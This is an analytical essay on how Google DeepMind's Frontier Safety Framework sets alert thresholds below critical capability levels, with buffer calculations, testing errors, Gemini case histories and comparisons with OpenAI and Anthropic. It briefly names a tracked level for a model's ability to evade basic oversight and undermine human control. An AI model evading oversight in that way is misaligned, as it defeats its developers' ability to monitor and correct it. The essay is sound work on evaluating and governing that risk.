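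Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets out one such scheme. The current version, 3.1, defines limits called *critical capability levels* in four areas: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research. A model reaches the critical level for cyberattacks when it gives attackers enough help to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale".

The company runs "early warning evaluations" to estimate how close a model is to each level. An alert threshold is meant to flag that a model may reach the level before the next full assessment. When a model crosses an alert threshold, staff and outside experts study the risk and draw up a response plan, usually to add safeguards against misuse and theft of the model.

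### From a number to a judgement

Version 1.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, set a numerical buffer between the alert and a critical level of capability. The company aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in *effective compute* and after every three months of fine-tuning. Effective compute combines model size, data, computing power and better algorithms. The company would design the tests so that a model would pass them, and raise the alert, before it came within either interval of a critical level. In effective compute, the alert would come at or below one-sixth (17%) of the limit. If a model passed the tests before the safeguards were ready, the company "would put on hold" further development or deployment, or add measures such as more precise tests.

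The term "alert threshold" first appears in version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (February 2025). There the company promised to test "regularly" and no longer gave an interval. It also now said that a response plan "may involve" a hold.

Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) ties risk assessments to the first external release of a new frontier model and to later versions with materially greater capabilities. Its section on response plans doesn't mention a hold. The framework also lets the company base its threshold for AI research on how fast its own research is accelerating instead of on test scores. That is reasonable for this area, because a company can directly observe whether its models are speeding up its work.

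Version 3.1 allows expert assessments and other evidence to count towards any alert threshold. Its glossary places the thresholds "marginally earlier" than the critical levels, although in May 2025 the company had described them as "significantly below" those levels.

These changes make the scheme more flexible but harder to check. An outsider could compare the 2024 buffer with the actual gap between tests. Version 3.1 sets neither a maximum gap between tests nor a minimum distance between the threshold and the limit.

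### Tracked capability levels

Version 3.1 also introduced *tracked capability levels*, for risks that are significant but not severe. One covers help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The other covers a model's ability to understand its own situation and evade basic oversight. A model reaches this second level when the company can no longer rule out that the model could significantly undermine human control.

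A tracked level is a lower limit with its own safeguards, and it serves a different purpose from an alert threshold. If a model reaches the tracked level for weapons, its remaining risk must be assessed before external release, even if the model is years away from the critical level. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside commentary, describes this as a proportionate response before a model reaches a critical level.

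Tracked levels may give some extra warning of the critical levels above them, but they don't have alert thresholds of their own. There is also no tracked level for cyberattacks, the area where Gemini models have most often reached an alert threshold.

### How far below the limit?

The upper-bound formula given earlier assumes that the signal rises at a steady rate, but some measures of AI capability grow exponentially. If a measure doubles every *d* months and assessments are *T* months apart, the upper bound *U* for a limit *L* is:

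U = L / 2^(T/d)

If the measure doubles every four months and is assessed every six, it grows by a factor of 2^1.5, or 2.8, between assessments. The threshold can be at most 35% of the limit, because a model just below 35% would trigger no alert and its successor could reach the limit by the next assessment.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated a shorter doubling time, 89 days since 2024, for the length of task that a model completes half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person needs. At that rate, it grows by a factor of about 4.1 in six months, so the threshold can be at most 24% of the limit. Task length only illustrates the calculation, because Google DeepMind doesn't define any critical level in those terms.

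The time between assessments may also be only part of the response time:

| Total response time | Highest threshold, doubling every 4 months | Highest threshold, doubling every 89 days |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 59% of the limit | 49% of the limit |
| 6 months | 35% | 24% |
| 9 months | 21% | 12% |
| 12 months | 13% | 6% |

If assessments are six months apart and the safeguards take another three months to build, the nine-month row applies. The developer could use the six-month row if it is willing to delay the release until the safeguards are ready. A delay works like an automatic trip, but it doesn't prevent harm from the developer's own use of the model or from someone stealing it.

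The calculation may explain why Google DeepMind has described its thresholds in two different ways. With a four-month doubling time, a threshold at 35% of the limit is far below it in capability but only six months earlier in time. If "marginally earlier" meant 95% of the limit, there would be only nine days' warning.

If the threshold is very low, current models may already exceed it, and every new model would then raise an alert. Testing more often allows a higher threshold. With a four-month doubling time, assessments every three months instead of six would raise the upper bound on the threshold from 35% to 59% of the limit.

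### Errors in the tests

Capability tests can understate what a model can do. Testers may give it poor instructions, too few tools or too little computing time, and attackers may get more out of it later. This is called *under-elicitation*. Suppose random error could make a result 20% too low, and outsiders with better tools could increase the measured capability by half. The highest threshold for six-monthly assessments would then be:

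35% × 0.8 / 1.5 = 19% of the limit

Google DeepMind tries to reduce this error by testing models with suitable tools and computing time. In its cyber tests, the company counts a challenge as solved if at least one attempt succeeds, and allows between 10 and 200 attempts, depending on the model and the difficulty. A model with a 1% chance of success per attempt would solve a challenge about 10% of the time in 10 attempts, but 87% of the time in 200. The number of attempts could therefore determine whether a model crosses an alert threshold.

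A test can also become too easy to show how far a model is from the limit. If one model solves 11 of 12 challenges, its successor can solve only one more, however much better it is. Harder tests can measure some further improvement, but a model that solves none of them also gives little information. If a model fails all 13 challenges in a random sample of realistic attacks, it could still carry out up to about 21% of such attacks, at 95% confidence.

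The critical level itself has no score, so experts have to judge whether a set of test results would translate into severe harm. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, acknowledges that setting and evaluating cyber thresholds can be challenging. The percentages above therefore can't be applied directly to Google DeepMind's tests, though they do show how much room a developer needs.

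### Gemini models that reached an alert threshold

Google DeepMind reported alerts for at least four models between May 2025 and February 2026. The cyber scores below are for challenges at the level of an experienced security professional:

| Model | Alert | Cyber result | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, May 2025 | Cyber | 4 of 12 | More frequent tests and faster work on safeguards |
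| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, August 2025 | Cyber and weapons | 4 of 12 | Extra safeguards and further study |
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | Cyber | 11 of 12, and 0 of 13 on harder tests | Continued safeguards |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026 | Cyber | Higher than Gemini 3 Pro, no score given | Extra tests and continued safeguards |

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) said that revised models could reach the critical level for cyberattacks in the next few months. At the time, that level meant cutting the cost of high-impact attacks at least tenfold. The alert led to action before the company believed any model had reached the limit, which is how an alert threshold should work.

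The weapons alert gave much less warning. In the same document, dated 9 May 2025, the company said it was confident that models developed before the next regular tests were unlikely to reach any other critical level. Twelve weeks later, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) reported a full set of tests, which the company had run because this model differed so much from earlier ones. The model had enough technical knowledge to reach the alert threshold for weapons, and the company couldn't yet say whether the model had also reached the critical level.

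The company released Deep Think with extra safeguards, including usage monitoring and blocks on dangerous answers, and later concluded that the model had not reached the critical level. The prediction in May therefore held, according to the company's own analysis. But the alert came at the same time as the possible breach of the limit, so the company had to have the safeguards ready almost immediately. This case required testing after an unusual jump in capability as well as at regular intervals.

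Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a large increase in cyber skills, with Gemini 3 Pro solving 11 of the 12 hard challenges, compared with 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models. The earlier model cards had listed 4 for the 2.5 models, so newer versions, better tools or more attempts may account for part of the difference. Gemini 3 Pro used an unintended shortcut on two challenges, but the experts thought it could probably have solved both properly, and the company counted them as solved to be cautious.

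The 13 harder challenges simulate complete multi-stage attacks, and Gemini 3 Pro finished none of them. The company took this as confirmation that the model was below the critical level. The result is good evidence that the model couldn't reliably carry out a whole attack alone, but weaker evidence about how much it could help a skilled attacker who did some of the stages. Results for each stage would show more clearly how close the model was.

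Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), another model card, reports that the next model was stronger again but still below the critical level. The model averaged 1.27 on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which a human-written solution scores 1, and this was below the alert threshold for AI research. The company published neither this threshold nor the one for cyberattacks, so readers can't calculate how much room remained.

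### Raising a threshold after an alert

Under version 3.1, when a model reaches an alert threshold but Google DeepMind judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still "distant" from the critical level, the response plan may include "updating the alert threshold to ensure the safety buffer remains ...". In versions 2.0 and 3.0, the option in this situation was additional assessment. The new wording allows Google DeepMind to lower the threshold as well as raise it, but raising it is more likely when the model is judged distant from the critical level.

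There is a good case for allowing this. The company set its first thresholds with little experience of how test scores relate to real harm, so some were probably wrong. In May 2025 it thought a model might reach the critical cyber level within months, but nine months later it judged that Gemini 3.1 Pro had not reached it. Meanwhile, all four models in the table reached the cyber alert threshold. An alert that every new model triggers is like a standing alarm in a chemical plant, and a higher threshold on a harder test could make it useful again.

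A company may mistake a correct warning for a false alarm, because a useful alert triggers while the model is still some distance below the limit. Suppose the limit is 100, the threshold is 35 and a model scores 40. If scores double every four months, the model's successor will reach 100 in a little over five months. If the company raised the threshold to 60 because 40 seemed far from the limit, the alert would disappear, and the score would be 113 at the next assessment six months later.

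A higher threshold is justified only if something in the upper-bound calculation has changed. If better tests showed that the limit was 200, the threshold could rise to about 70. If the company began testing every three months, the threshold could rise to 59 with the original limit. A low score for the current model doesn't justify a higher threshold, because it changes neither the limit nor the time available.

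Google DeepMind's weapons tests show how hard it is to tell whether a new alert threshold is better calibrated or misses a real warning. Deep Think reached the alert threshold in August 2025, but Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the new one in November. The company explained that its updated framework was "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm". Gemini 3 Pro was no less knowledgeable, as it scored higher on a test of laboratory biology and its score on a virology test did not change significantly.

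The company had also redefined the critical level. The old definition was based on help with scientific protocols that substantially increased someone's ability to cause mass casualties. The new one is based on additional expected harm on a severe scale in specified scenarios. Expert testers found that Gemini 3 Pro mostly saved time compared with searching the web, and offered little that was new or detailed enough to act on. Their finding supports the decision, and the company kept its safeguards in place. But the report doesn't say whether Deep Think, the older model, would have reached the new threshold. Applying the new threshold to Deep Think would show how much of the change came from the new calibration.

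That change came before version 3.1, so it wasn't made under the new clause. The clause would allow similar changes without a new framework, but it sets no minimum for "distant" and doesn't require the company to publish the old and new thresholds. The company could use the clause to recalibrate soundly, but outsiders can't tell whether a particular update is sound. As with a change to an industrial alarm, the company should record which part of the calculation changed and have someone outside the release decision approve the change.

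### How OpenAI and Anthropic handle the distance

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares policies from twelve developers. One shared element is a capability threshold at which a model would pose severe risk and need new safeguards. This threshold corresponds to an operational limit, so each developer also needs a way to tell when a model is approaching it.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels, High and Critical. High is a limit with its own safeguards, but reaching it can also be a warning that a model may soon reach Critical. In February 2026, OpenAI treated a model as High in cybersecurity for the first time, as a precaution, according to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*. Six months later, it said it couldn't rule out that GPT-6 Astra would reach Critical, and on 1 September it placed Astra at that level, according to *Path to Astra* (September 2026).

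OpenAI therefore had about six months between the High designation and the warning about Astra. But the time between two fixed levels shrinks when progress speeds up. Under its approach, Google DeepMind is supposed to lower the threshold or test more often if faster progress makes the buffer too small. OpenAI's approach has the advantage that reaching High itself requires safeguards, so the company has less reason to dismiss it as a false alarm.

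Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 around Frontier Safety Roadmaps and Risk Reports. A written assessment can give more detail than a single alert about how close a model is to a limit. In the *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026), for example, Anthropic said that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that it had not crossed the threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. However, judgements like this are harder to compare between models than scores against a fixed threshold.

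The response to a warning has also become less certain. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) that Anthropic's new policy dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Google DeepMind still requires the remaining risk to be acceptable before it releases a model that has reached a critical level, but it no longer explicitly commits to consider a hold when a model reaches an alert threshold. If safeguards take longer than expected, the value of the warning depends on whether managers are willing to delay the release.
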